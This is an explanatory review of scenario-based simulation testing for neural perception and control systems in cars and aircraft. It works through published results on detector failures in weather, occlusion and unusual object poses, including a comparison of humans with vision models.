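# Failures of neural perception and control found by scenario-based simulation testing

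## How simulated scenarios expose failures

Scenario-based simulation testing is used to find faults in automated vehicles, aircraft and robots before they operate in the physical world. Engineers describe a type of situation, generate many variations of it in a simulator, run the system in each one, and keep the runs in which it violated a stated requirement. Much of the interest in this method comes from the use of neural networks, which now handle a large part of perception in these machines and, increasingly, some of the decision-making.

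Road testing is slow, and the situations that matter most, such as the seconds before a crash, are rare and dangerous to stage. Mathematical proof can establish properties of small neural networks, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes networks with millions of parameters as generally too large for it. Testers therefore treat the system as a black box, choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. A simulator provides the true position of every object, so nobody has to label images by hand.

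### From sensor to steering

An automated car repeats one cycle as it drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localization module places the vehicle on a map. Perception finds the objects around the vehicle and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning chooses a trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle then moves, so the next camera image comes from a slightly different place. Engineers call all this software a driving stack and the vehicle it drives the ego vehicle.

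Perception is the part of an autonomous system most likely to be a neural network. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, has a fairly typical mix of learned and hand-written components. According to its *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, version 2.0.0 uses learned models for tasks such as detecting objects in lidar data, and offers a learned planner as an option. The default planner still follows hand-written rules (*Architecture 1.0*). An experimental aircraft taxiing system from Boeing similarly uses a network to estimate the plane's position from a camera image and a hand-written controller to steer.

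Some newer vehicles replace the separate modules with an end-to-end policy, a learned model that maps sensor data to a driving plan or action. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the industry is moving towards such models. Their failures are harder to trace. In a modular stack, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian is on the list of detected objects, but a single large network may not contain such a list.

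### Scenarios and test cases

A scenario describes a family of situations, usually with a probability distribution over the things that vary. For example, a scenario for testing whether a detector can find a car partly hidden behind another might place a camera car on a road with a near car in view. A far car stands 4 to 10 m beyond the near car and 1.25 to 2.75 m to its left or right, so that some of it still shows. Each car points within 10 degrees of the direction of the road. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used almost exactly this description to generate images for a car detector.

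The distances and headings are semantic parameters, meaning meaningful properties of the scene that the tester can vary. Others include car model, paint colour, weather and time of day. A test case consists of one value drawn for each parameter. One draw might put a white van 6 m beyond a red saloon and 2 m to its left, at noon in the rain, and the next might put a black hatchback 9 m beyond a taxi at dusk. The simulator renders each test case as an image. Because the tester changes the scene rather than individual pixels, the image normally shows something that could exist.

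Fremont and colleagues point out that a dozen cars placed uniformly at random would often face sideways or overlap. A useful scenario therefore needs constraints as well as ranges of values. For example, objects must not intersect and must be visible to the camera. A scenario can be as broad as "a car on the road" or narrow enough to fix a single position. It can also include behaviour over time, such as a badly parked car that pulls out as the ego vehicle approaches.

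The studies in this field share a small set of tools:

- Scenic is a programming language in which a tester writes a scenario as a probability distribution, from which the computer draws test cases; *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) describes a later version with full three-dimensional shapes.
- VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, introduced, is a toolkit that searches a scenario for test cases in which a system violates its requirements, and stores them for analysis.
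- X-Plane is a flight simulator that can render a plane's camera images and compute its motion.
- CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with traffic, weather and simulated sensors, to which a tester can connect a complete driving stack.
- LGSVL, also known as SVL Simulator, is a driving simulator from the electronics company LG, which testers have used with the Apollo driving stack and whose active development LG suspended in January 2022.
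- Grand Theft Auto V is a commercial video game whose roads and cars researchers borrow to render realistic street images.

### Specifications and robustness values

An oracle is the rule for deciding whether a test run counts as a failure. In the more formal studies, it comes from a specification, which is a precise requirement on the run. For example, Boeing requires that its taxiing system always keep the plane within 1.5 m of the runway's centreline. The plane's distance from the centreline, to the left or the right, is called the cross-track error.

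A yes-or-no verdict would discard useful information, since a plane that strays by 1.4 m has passed but only just. Testers therefore compute a robustness value, written ρ, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates its specification. For the centreline requirement it is

ρ = min over time of (1.5 − |cross-track error|)

The bracket gives the remaining margin in metres at each instant, and ρ is the smallest margin over the whole run. If the error peaks at 2.3 m, then ρ = 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8, and the run violates the specification by 0.8 m. If the error peaks at 1.1 m, then ρ = 0.4 and the run passes. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats the borderline case, ρ = 0, as inconclusive.

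Falsification is the search for test cases that violate a specification, and each one found is called a counterexample. Purely random testing can take very long to find a rare failure. The robustness value ρ can guide the search, because a run with ρ = 0.1 suggests that somewhat worse conditions nearby might cause a failure. The search can then move toward conditions that lower ρ further.

Because ρ is a minimum over time, it depends on a single instant, so a plane that strays to 2.3 m for half a second scores the same −0.8 as one that stays there for twenty seconds. In the driving benchmark *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) considered scoring how far a car intrudes on the safe distance to other vehicles by either the single worst intrusion or the sum of all intrusions. The choice can change which of two drives scores better. Corso and colleagues note that when a specification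 combines several quantities, the one with the largest numerical values can dominate ρ, whatever its importance for safety.

The Boeing requirement that the plane always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline also needs adjusting if the plane starts farther away than that. A plane that starts 6 m off violates the requirement immediately, however it steers. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) wanted to include such starts in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, so they used a weaker specification, which requires the plane to come within 1.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay within that distance from then on.

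Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the general rule for scoring statements of this kind. "Always" takes the minimum over time, because the worst moment decides. "Eventually" takes the maximum, because one good moment is enough. The new specification nests one inside the other:

ρ = max over s from 0 to 10 seconds of [ min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − |cross-track error at time t|) ]

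Here s is the moment from which the plane must stay near the line. Moving s later only removes moments from the inner minimum, so the maximum is always reached at s = 10. The specification therefore ignores the first 10 seconds and requires an error of at most 1.5 m for the rest of the run. A plane that starts 6 m off the line but has a maximum error of 0.4 m after 10 seconds scores ρ = 1.1. One that reaches the line after 4 seconds but drifts 2.3 m away at 20 seconds scores −0.8.

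### Component tests and closed-loop tests

A detector on its own has no equally clear standard to meet. Dreossi and colleagues consider a formal specification of a perception task extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write, because nobody can define a car in terms of pixels. Testers can instead compare the detector's output with the simulator's list of objects. This is a component test, which checks one part on fixed inputs.

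Two standard measures of a detector's performance are precision, the share of predicted objects that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a set of images contains 10 cars, and the detector draws 8 boxes, 6 of which each match a different real car. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. A detector can score high on one measure and low on the other. Fremont and colleagues found an image of a single car that their detector reported as three cars, which gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 33.3%. A detector that reports only the most obvious cars would have high precision and low recall.

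The tester cannot tell from either figure whether the vehicle would have crashed. If the perception system detects three cars where there is only one, the planner might still brake correctly. To find out, the tester needs a closed loop, in which the system's actions determine what it senses next. The requirement then applies to the whole system's behaviour, which makes it much easier to state.

An example from Dreossi and colleagues shows how component tests and closed-loop tests measure the same error differently. A broken-down car and some traffic cones block a simulated road. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the controller starts to change lanes when that estimate drops below 15 m. The search found a case in which the broken-down car was orange and the network failed to detect the orange cones in front of it. The lane change began too late, and the ego vehicle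 hit the broken-down car. A component test would have counted a few missed objects, a small loss of recall. The closed-loop test exposed the collision, which depended on the 15 m rule and the ego vehicle's speed as well as on the network.

Closed-loop failures do not always involve perception. Fremont and colleagues used CARLA to test a driving agent that had a planner and a controller but no perception component. The ego vehicle turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light, and the specification required the two cars to stay more than 5 m apart. The agent violated it in about 21% of 2,000 tests on one map and 17% on another.

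### What a failure rate measures

The 21% is the agent's failure rate in encounters with a car running a red light, weighted in the way the testers chose. The scenario specified such a car in every test case, at a speed between 5 and 12 m/s, so the figure is not the agent's failure rate at junctions in general.

Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure as an average over a model of the disturbances the system will meet, so the probability depends on the model. In a hypothetical example, a detector fails in 20% of rainy night scenes and 2% of all others. A test set with half its cases drawn from rainy nights gives a failure rate of 11%, but if rainy nights make up 5% of real driving, the rate on the road is 2.9%, even with a perfect simulator. Oversampling hard conditions is a sensible way to learn about them, but the resulting overall failure rate applies only to the test set.

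A search guided by earlier results distorts the share of failing runs further, because it concentrates its runs where failures are likely. A better search therefore raises the share even when the vehicle is no less safe. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses this share to measure how well falsification performs, and assesses the estimated probability of failure separately.

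A single counterexample refutes the claim that the system always meets its specification in the simulated scenario, but it does not show how common the failure is. A long list of counterexamples does not show this either, because falsification tends to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Many entries on the list may therefore come from the same fault. Finding no counterexamples does not prove that the system is safe, although confidence grows as the testers cover more of the scenario.

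The cause of a failure can be hard to identify because a test case fixes all its parameters at once. A failure with an orange car, at dusk, in rain, on a bend has at least four possible causes, which may also act in combination. Testers can rerun the case with one parameter changed. They can also give the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate and see whether the failure goes away. Sometimes the test itself is at fault. If Fremont and colleagues had started their plane too far from the centreline to get back within 10 seconds, even a perfect controller would have failed, so they limited the starting positions and angles to ensure that a successful run was always possible.

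## Car detectors tested on rendered scenes

Between 2018 and 2020, Fremont and colleagues published experiments on SqueezeDet, a compact neural network that draws boxes around cars in camera images. They described scenes in Scenic, rendered them in Grand Theft Auto V, and tested the detector on its own with the still images. SqueezeDet is now an old design, and its error rates can't be used to predict those of newer detectors. The experiments are still worth following in detail because they vary the scene in a controlled way and readers can check the conclusions against the published tables.

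The Scenic program selected each car from 13 models, chose its colour using statistics on real cars, and set the time of day and one of 14 types of weather. The game does not provide a map of its roads, so Fremont and colleagues reconstructed one from an overhead picture. Because the map was imperfect, they had to manually discard images in which a car stood on a pavement or central reservation.

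A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box around a car, divided by the area the two boxes cover together, exceeds 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5 and fails. Such a misplaced box lowers both precision and recall, because the prediction is wrong and the car remains undetected. A surplus box lowers only precision and a missing box mainly lowers recall, so the two figures together are a good hint about the kind of error.

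### Weather and light

Fremont and colleagues wrote general scenarios with one, two, three and four cars, each facing within 10 degrees of the direction of the road. They trained SqueezeDet on 1,000 images from each scenario, 4,000 in all, and tested it on 200 new images. They then restricted the same scenarios to noon in sunny weather and to midnight in rain.

| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
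|---|---|---|
| All weather and times of day | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights the detector found almost as many cars as at noon, but the share of its boxes that were wrong rose from about 14% to 27%. Misplaced boxes would also have left cars undetected, so most of the additional errors must be surplus boxes, either on a car the detector had already found or on something else in the scene.

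The drop is probably too large to be due to chance in which scenes the program sampled. When Fremont and colleagues enlarged the general test set to 400 images for a later experiment, precision changed by only 0.2 points. They suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since their default settings make rain less likely than dry weather. That is plausible, but the test changed rain and darkness together, so it cannot show which of them caused the drop. Testing the detector on dry midnights and rainy noons would have separated the two effects.

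### Partly hidden cars

For the overlap test, Fremont and colleagues used the scenario from the previous section in which one car stands partly behind another. This time they trained the detector on 5,000 images from "Driving in the Matrix", a data set other researchers had made by taking screenshots while the game's AI drove around. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with a detector trained on 1,000 Scenic images of two cars in unrestricted positions. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

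| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the Matrix | Driving in the Matrix | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| Driving in the Matrix | Overlapping cars | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| Two cars, any position | Two cars, any position | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Two cars, any position | Overlapping cars | 94.6% | 82.1% |

The detector trained on the Matrix images loses 10 points of precision on overlapping cars, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to poorer bounding boxes. Its recall is far higher on the overlap images, even though they were meant to be harder. They attribute this to every overlap image containing exactly two cars, whereas a Matrix image can contain many. If the detector finds only the four nearest cars in a street scene of ten, its recall is 40%, but finding one car out of two gives 50%.

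This difference between the test sets makes the 10-point loss hard to interpret. Average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, is 36.1% on the Matrix images and 61.7% on the overlapping cars, so the overlapping cars are the easier set by that measure. The comparison may therefore reflect the number and size of the cars as much as the overlap.

The comparison in the appendix is much cleaner, because both test sets come from Scenic and every image has two cars. Precision falls by 2 points and recall by almost 14, while results vary by about 1 point between training runs. The detector misses 18% of the cars in the overlap images, compared with 4% in the other set. If it never misses both cars in an image, it misses one car in about 36% of the overlap images. The typical error with overlapping cars is therefore an undetected car, which is not apparent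 from the headline figures of 72.9% and 62.8%.

### One car detected as three

The image in which SqueezeDet detected three cars showed only one, from behind and at a slight angle. To find the cause of the error, Fremont and colleagues wrote nine variants of the scene, each of which kept some features of the original and let others vary. They rendered 150 images of each variant.

| What varied | Precision |
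|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position, heading and colour, all slightly | 62.8% |
| Position, with the car still close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, with the car still close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Car model, with the car still close | 58.6% |

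Recall stayed above 98% throughout, so the detector almost never missed the car. Each image contained one car, so a precision of 50% means roughly one extra box per image. If precision rises well above the original 33.3% when a feature varies, that feature probably contributed to the failure. If precision stays low, the fixed features are enough to cause the failure.

Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model and colour mattered most and the background least. In the later variants, letting the angle vary raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%, so they found that angle mattered too. They also concluded that the car's closeness to the camera mattered, and that its model made little difference when it was close.

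The conclusion that the background is unimportant does not hold up well. Precision was 80.3% when model and colour varied at the original location, but fell to 61.3% when the background varied as well. The original location seems to have made most cars fairly easy to detect but this one hard. The effect of the background depends on the car in front of it, and changing one feature at a time from a single starting image can easily miss such an interaction.

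The evidence on distance is also weaker than it looks. Keeping the car close lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4%, and Fremont and colleagues took this 6.5-point drop as confirmation that closeness matters. Varying the model of a close car raised precision from 53.1% to 58.6%, and they called this effect small, although at 5.5 points it is nearly the same size. Both differences may be partly noise. If precision varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is reasonable when most images score 100%, 50% or 33%, the difference between two sets of 150 images has a standard error of about 3 points.

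The table also does not separate the effect of the car's model from that of its colour. The variant that reached 80.3% changed both, and the only one that changed the model alone gained 5.5 points, so colour may account for much of the improvement. The table does show that the car's appearance, in combination with its location, strongly affected this failure. Evidence from outside the table better supports closeness as a factor. Retraining on close cars reduced false detections, and a later study of the same detector design also identified distance as a factor, using a different method.

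### Rules for when the detector fails

Working through variants by hand is slow and depends on the tester's guesses. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated the diagnosis in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*. Their method produces short rules about the scene, such as "the car is less than 9 m away", that predict when the detector will fail.

They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the game and wrote four Scenic scenarios for it. For each scenario they rendered 950 images, marked SqueezeDet's output on each as correct or incorrect, and gave these labels and the scenes' semantic parameters to a rule-learning program. They checked the rules that predict correct detection on another 950 images. For each rule that predicts failure, they added the rule to the Scenic program as a constraint, rendered 500 new images and counted the errors.

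Kim and colleagues used decision trees and a method called anchors to learn rules. A decision tree splits the whole set of images with a series of yes-or-no questions about their parameters. Anchors starts from one image and looks for a few conditions that nearly guarantee the same result in similar scenes. It found the best rules for failure in three of the four scenarios.

The clearest result came from a scenario in which a car juts out over a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 m from the camera. SqueezeDet was correct in 65.3% of these images. It was correct in 89.4% of those where the car was more than about 11 m away, but failed in 87.2% of those where the car was within 8.84 m and was a Pranger, one of the game's car models.

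Distance also mattered when one car hid part of another at a junction. The detector failed in 27.7% of all images of this scene, but in 44.9% of those in which the nearer car was less than 11.3 m away, the time was after 7:30 and the weather was not the game's "neutral" setting. Kim and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that the detector does worse on close cars, which fill more of the image. The reason is probably that the training set contained few close cars, since cars scattered evenly over the visible road are mostly far away.

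Some rules are less informative. In a scenario with one car cutting in and another straying over the centre line, the best rule for failure specifies the models of three cars and ranges for their colours. The rule raised the failure rate on new images from 10.4% to 57.3%, so it does describe a real pattern. But if the program draws each car from 14 models at random, only about 1 scene in 2,700 has that combination of models, and the colour limits make matching scenes even rarer. Kim and colleagues list the rule as covering 87.1% of the scenario's feature space, which is hard to reconcile with such narrow conditions. An engineer could use the rule to produce more failures, but would learn little from it about what to fix.

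The rules depend on how images are labelled. Kim and colleagues labelled an image correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.8. An image of one car with one surplus box has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 score is 0.67 and it fails. An image of four cars with one undetected scores 0.86 and passes. Failure rates from crowded scenes are therefore not comparable with those from single-car scenes, and a rule can fail to account for a missed car.

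The game also added pedestrians near the camera that the Scenic program had not specified, and the detector often reported them as cars. The recorded parameters did not include these pedestrians, so no rule could include them either. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did poorly in the junction scenario. They also kept the camera's position and direction fixed within each scenario, so a rule that works at one junction may not work at another.

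### Current detectors in fog

Newer tests mostly use simulators built for driving research, which give the tester more control than a commercial game. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) rendered the same CARLA scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. Only the fog differs between versions, so any change in detection must come from it. The researchers trained YOLOv8, a widely used camera detector from 2023, on clear scenes and tested it on 7,188 images at each density.

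| Training | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 80.8% | 62.3% |
| Clear | Light fog (visibility 165 m) | 81.8% | 55.8% |
| Clear | Moderate fog (100 m) | 77.5% | 44.0% |
| Clear | Dense fog (50 m) | 68.9% | 25.3% |
| Dense fog | Dense fog (50 m) | 85.1% | 59.1% |

The main failure here is missed vehicles, and recall falls well before precision does, which is nearly the reverse of SqueezeDet's trouble with rainy nights. The last row shows that most of the recall lost to dense fog was recoverable. A detector of the same design, trained on dense fog, found more than twice as many vehicles in the same images. The detector trained on clear images had not learned to use such faint evidence.

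Panwar and colleagues found a different pattern in TransFusion-L, a detector that uses only lidar. After training in light fog, its average precision was 91.3% in light fog and 75.5% in dense fog. Training it on dense fog instead raised its precision in dense fog only to 76.4%, so most of the loss comes from missing sensor data, not the choice of training data.

The physics of fog explains much of this difference. In the camera model, an object at distance d keeps a fraction exp(−βd) of its contrast, where β measures the density of the fog. In dense fog β is about 0.06 per metre, so a car 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, which doubles the exponent, so only 5% of the echo from the same car remains. Beyond about 36 m the simulated lidar receives almost nothing.

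Real weather may impair car detection less than these figures suggest. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared YOLO models and two other kinds of camera detector on real images of bad weather. Cars remained comparatively easy to detect in most conditions, while bus detection depended more on visibility.

### Current detectors and hidden objects

Partly hidden objects still delay detection. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) reports tests of five camera detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, on an approach to a stop sign in CARLA. The vehicle travels at 30 mph and needs 25.55 m to stop on a dry road. The detectors pass if their average confidence that they see a stop sign reaches 0.75 before the vehicle is that close to the sign.

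In clear weather with an unobstructed view of the sign, the detectors passed comfortably. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, their average confidence was still almost zero at 25.55 m and rose above 0.75 only within 13.55 m. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, average confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the vehicle came closer, and passed the threshold at about 12.55 m. Dense fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather settings.

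The stopping distance makes this test more informative than recall alone, because recall counts a sign detected at 12 m as found even though that is too late to stop. However, the ambulance hides a different part of the sign at each distance, so some of the delay may come from occlusion that no detector could overcome. A low average can also mean that two of the five detectors clearly detected the sign and three did not.

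Results on real roadside images suggest that camera detectors can detect partly hidden vehicles if they have trained on similar scenes. In *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026), a detector correctly matched 7,108 vehicles, 3,701 of them partly hidden. It missed 223 vehicles and drew inadequate boxes around another 244. Even if all 467 errors involved partly hidden vehicles, the detector would still have found 89% of them. However, the cameras were fixed, which makes detection easier than it is from a moving vehicle.

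With lidar, much of the difficulty comes from lost data. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) measured the share of a vehicle's laser points that disappear when something blocks the view. The median loss was 52% for a 16-beam sensor and between 78% and 90% for sensors with 32, 80 and 128 beams. With more beams, more points remain on the vehicle in total, but the beams still cannot reach the parts hidden behind an obstacle.

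Lidar detectors can also make mistakes when vehicles are close together. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested PointPillars, an established lidar detector, on miniature vehicles. Average precision was 97.2% when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least 0.5, but 80.2% when the required overlap was 0.7, so a detector can score well at the usual threshold of 0.5 without locating vehicles precisely. Where several vehicles stood close together, PointPillars missed some and detected others that weren't there. It also produced inaccurate boxes where a vehicle was hidden.

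A second sensor helps if its view is clear. In one example from *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a detector using a partly blocked lidar didn't detect an object until five frames later, when the object was closer. With a clean camera image added, the detector found the object immediately.

### Sensitivity to a vehicle's appearance

The dependence on a car's model and colour also reappeared in *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), which starts from real road images and uses an image-generating model to change one feature of the scene, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. A second model then searches for features that the failing images share. Two of the researchers had worked on the SqueezeDet rules.

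One requirement was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 m ahead in the same lane. The system met this requirement in the original images, but consistently violated it when the vehicle ahead was changed to blue, green or teal. Among changes of vehicle type, changing to a truck caused the most violations. Teal was not among the colours the testers had supplied, so the method can find causes that nobody thought to specify.

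These images look more realistic than scenes from a video game, but a renderer can repaint a car without changing anything else. An image-generating model may also alter the car's outline, shadow or apparent distance, and any of these could contribute to the failure.

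## Objects seen in unusual poses

A tester can turn a 3D model of an object to any angle while keeping its shape, colour and lighting the same. If a network recognizes a fire engine standing on its wheels but not lying on its side, the rotation must have caused the error. The causes of SqueezeDet's errors were less clear because several features of the scene often varied at once.

Most experiments of this kind test image classifiers, which choose one label for a whole picture. Only a few test detectors, which also have to locate the object.

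### Random poses of traffic objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues tested Inception-v3 on images rendered from 3D models of 30 objects, mostly from traffic, such as a school bus, a motor scooter and a traffic light. Inception-v3 is a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When the objects stood upright on a plain background, the classifier labelled 83.2% of the images correctly, compared with 77.5% of real ImageNet photographs, so the rendering was good enough for the test.

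An object's pose is its orientation and position relative to the camera. Three angles describe the orientation: yaw turns a car left or right on its wheels, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. Alcorn and colleagues chose all three angles at random from the full 360 degrees, and also randomized the object's distance and its place in the picture. They rendered three million images of each object. Inception-v3 correctly classified only 3.09% of the images of the median object, which is the source of the often-quoted 97% misclassification rate. Accuracy ranged from 0.3% for a jeep to 50% for an umbrella, and the wrong labels included 990 of the 1,000 classes.

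The 97% reflects distance as well as rotation, because both varied and most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera. To separate the two, Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one parameter at a time. A random new pitch caused an error in 83% of cases, a new roll in 81%, a new yaw in 69% and a new distance in 81%. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. However, many of the starting poses were probably unusual already, since the classifier performed well on upright objects turned only in yaw.

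The same random search, run on five balls as a check, produced errors in only 4% to 5% of images of the three footballs. A volleyball and a table tennis ball had error rates of almost 50%, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball". A ball looks much the same from every side, so the low error rates for footballs suggest that changes in distance alone do not explain the failures on vehicles.

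Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would make the classifier give a particular wrong label. They estimated how a small change in each parameter affected the classifier's output, then moved the object in the direction that made the chosen label more likely. This method succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search.

Poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence usually fooled other networks too. Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, failed on 99.9% and 99.4% of them respectively. The AlexNet result means little, because that network misclassified 99.7% of random poses anyway. The result for YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of photographs, is more informative. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

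Training on the failures helped only with the objects in the training set. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 1,300 additional images of each object in poses that had caused errors. Its error rate on new random poses of these objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned to recognize the 30 training objects, perhaps from their colours and textures. Thirty objects may have been too few, because *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) reports that a later method of training on difficult viewpoints did improve the recognition of unseen objects.

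### Rotation without changes in distance

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, removed the effect of distance by showing every object at a fixed size in the centre of the image. Their data set, ObjectPose, contains 17 objects, each rotated about one axis at a time in steps of 2 degrees against two natural backgrounds and a grey one. They left out rotations that produce ordinary views, such as turning a lorry that stands on its wheels.

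Across 38 classifiers, accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower on objects rotated more than 10 degrees from upright than on the same objects within 10 degrees of upright. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images, and the largest was 45.5. The type of network made little difference. Networks trained on very large data sets generally did better, although SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, did not beat Noisy Student.

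All the networks did worst when the object was about 90 degrees from upright, probably because a lorry keeps its outline when it is upside down, but when it stands on its nose the camera may capture only its roof or underside.

Networks made more errors when changes were combined. When Abbas and Deny both rotated objects about all three axes and shrank them, even the best network was right only 75% of the time. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the accuracy under rotation multiplied by the accuracy under shrinking. A network that recognizes 80% of rotated objects and 90% of small ones would therefore recognize about 72% of objects that are both rotated and small.

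Engineers usually address such a weakness with data augmentation, altering the training images in the ways they want the network to tolerate. Blurring, recolouring or rotating a photograph is easy because the new image needs no information that the original lacks. But a photograph of an upright lorry doesn't show the underside, which may be visible when the lorry is overturned. Noisy Student had been trained on rotated photographs and handled them very well, but it did less well with objects rotated in three dimensions. To train for such rotations, engineers would need either an enormous number of photographs of overturned objects or a large library of realistic 3D models, and Abbas and Deny noted that no such library existed. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) tested 40 classifiers on deliberately difficult viewpoints and also found that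 standard augmentation gave little protection.

### Humans and networks on the same images

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) provided the human results that Abbas and Deny had lacked for comparison with their networks. The study used 147 images of 51 objects rendered without a background: 51 upright views, 51 rotated views that EfficientNet (the same Noisy Student network) had labelled correctly, and 45 rotated views that it had labelled incorrectly. For each image, 24 people and a range of models chose between the correct label and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses, so random guessing would score 50%.

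People first saw each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts visual processing. Later they saw it again with no time limit and took about 2 seconds on average.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Humans, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Humans, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
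| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The five vision networks' accuracy fell by over 30 percentage points, while people's didn't fall if they had enough time. The same networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects rotated by just 10 degrees, so the images' artificial look can't explain the drop.

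The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of images. EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of the rotated images, although it fails on only about 15% of random poses. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the images EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on the others. Weighting these by 85% and 15% gives about 76%, which is higher than 67% but still far below the human score.

It is unclear why Gemini, unlike the other models, is robust to unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues note that their 3D objects were available online, so Gemini may have trained on images of them. It may also have seen more rotated objects in general. However, *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that rotating the shapes in geometry puzzles strongly affected a Gemini model's answers but barely affected people's.

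At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the vision networks, but they made different mistakes. To compare mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ = (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors.

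All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people recognized the overall structure. People shown a jellyfish only briefly often chose "lampshade", but the networks identified it correctly, probably because they used the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on details and people more on structure. This is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples, and the researchers did not vary texture and shape separately.

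### Whether the poses are ambiguous

One objection is that people also fail to recognize objects in some poses. Abbas and Deny mention a hammerhead shark whose head is out of sight, and a jeep seen from below, which could be any car. Counting mistakes on such images as errors would penalize the network for lacking information that the image does not contain.

This objection does not apply to the images that Ollikka and colleagues used. People were right 98.9% of the time and did about as well on the images that EfficientNet had failed on as on the others, so the images contained enough information to choose between the two labels. The drop at 40 milliseconds shows that rotated objects are harder for people too, but people can identify them with more time.

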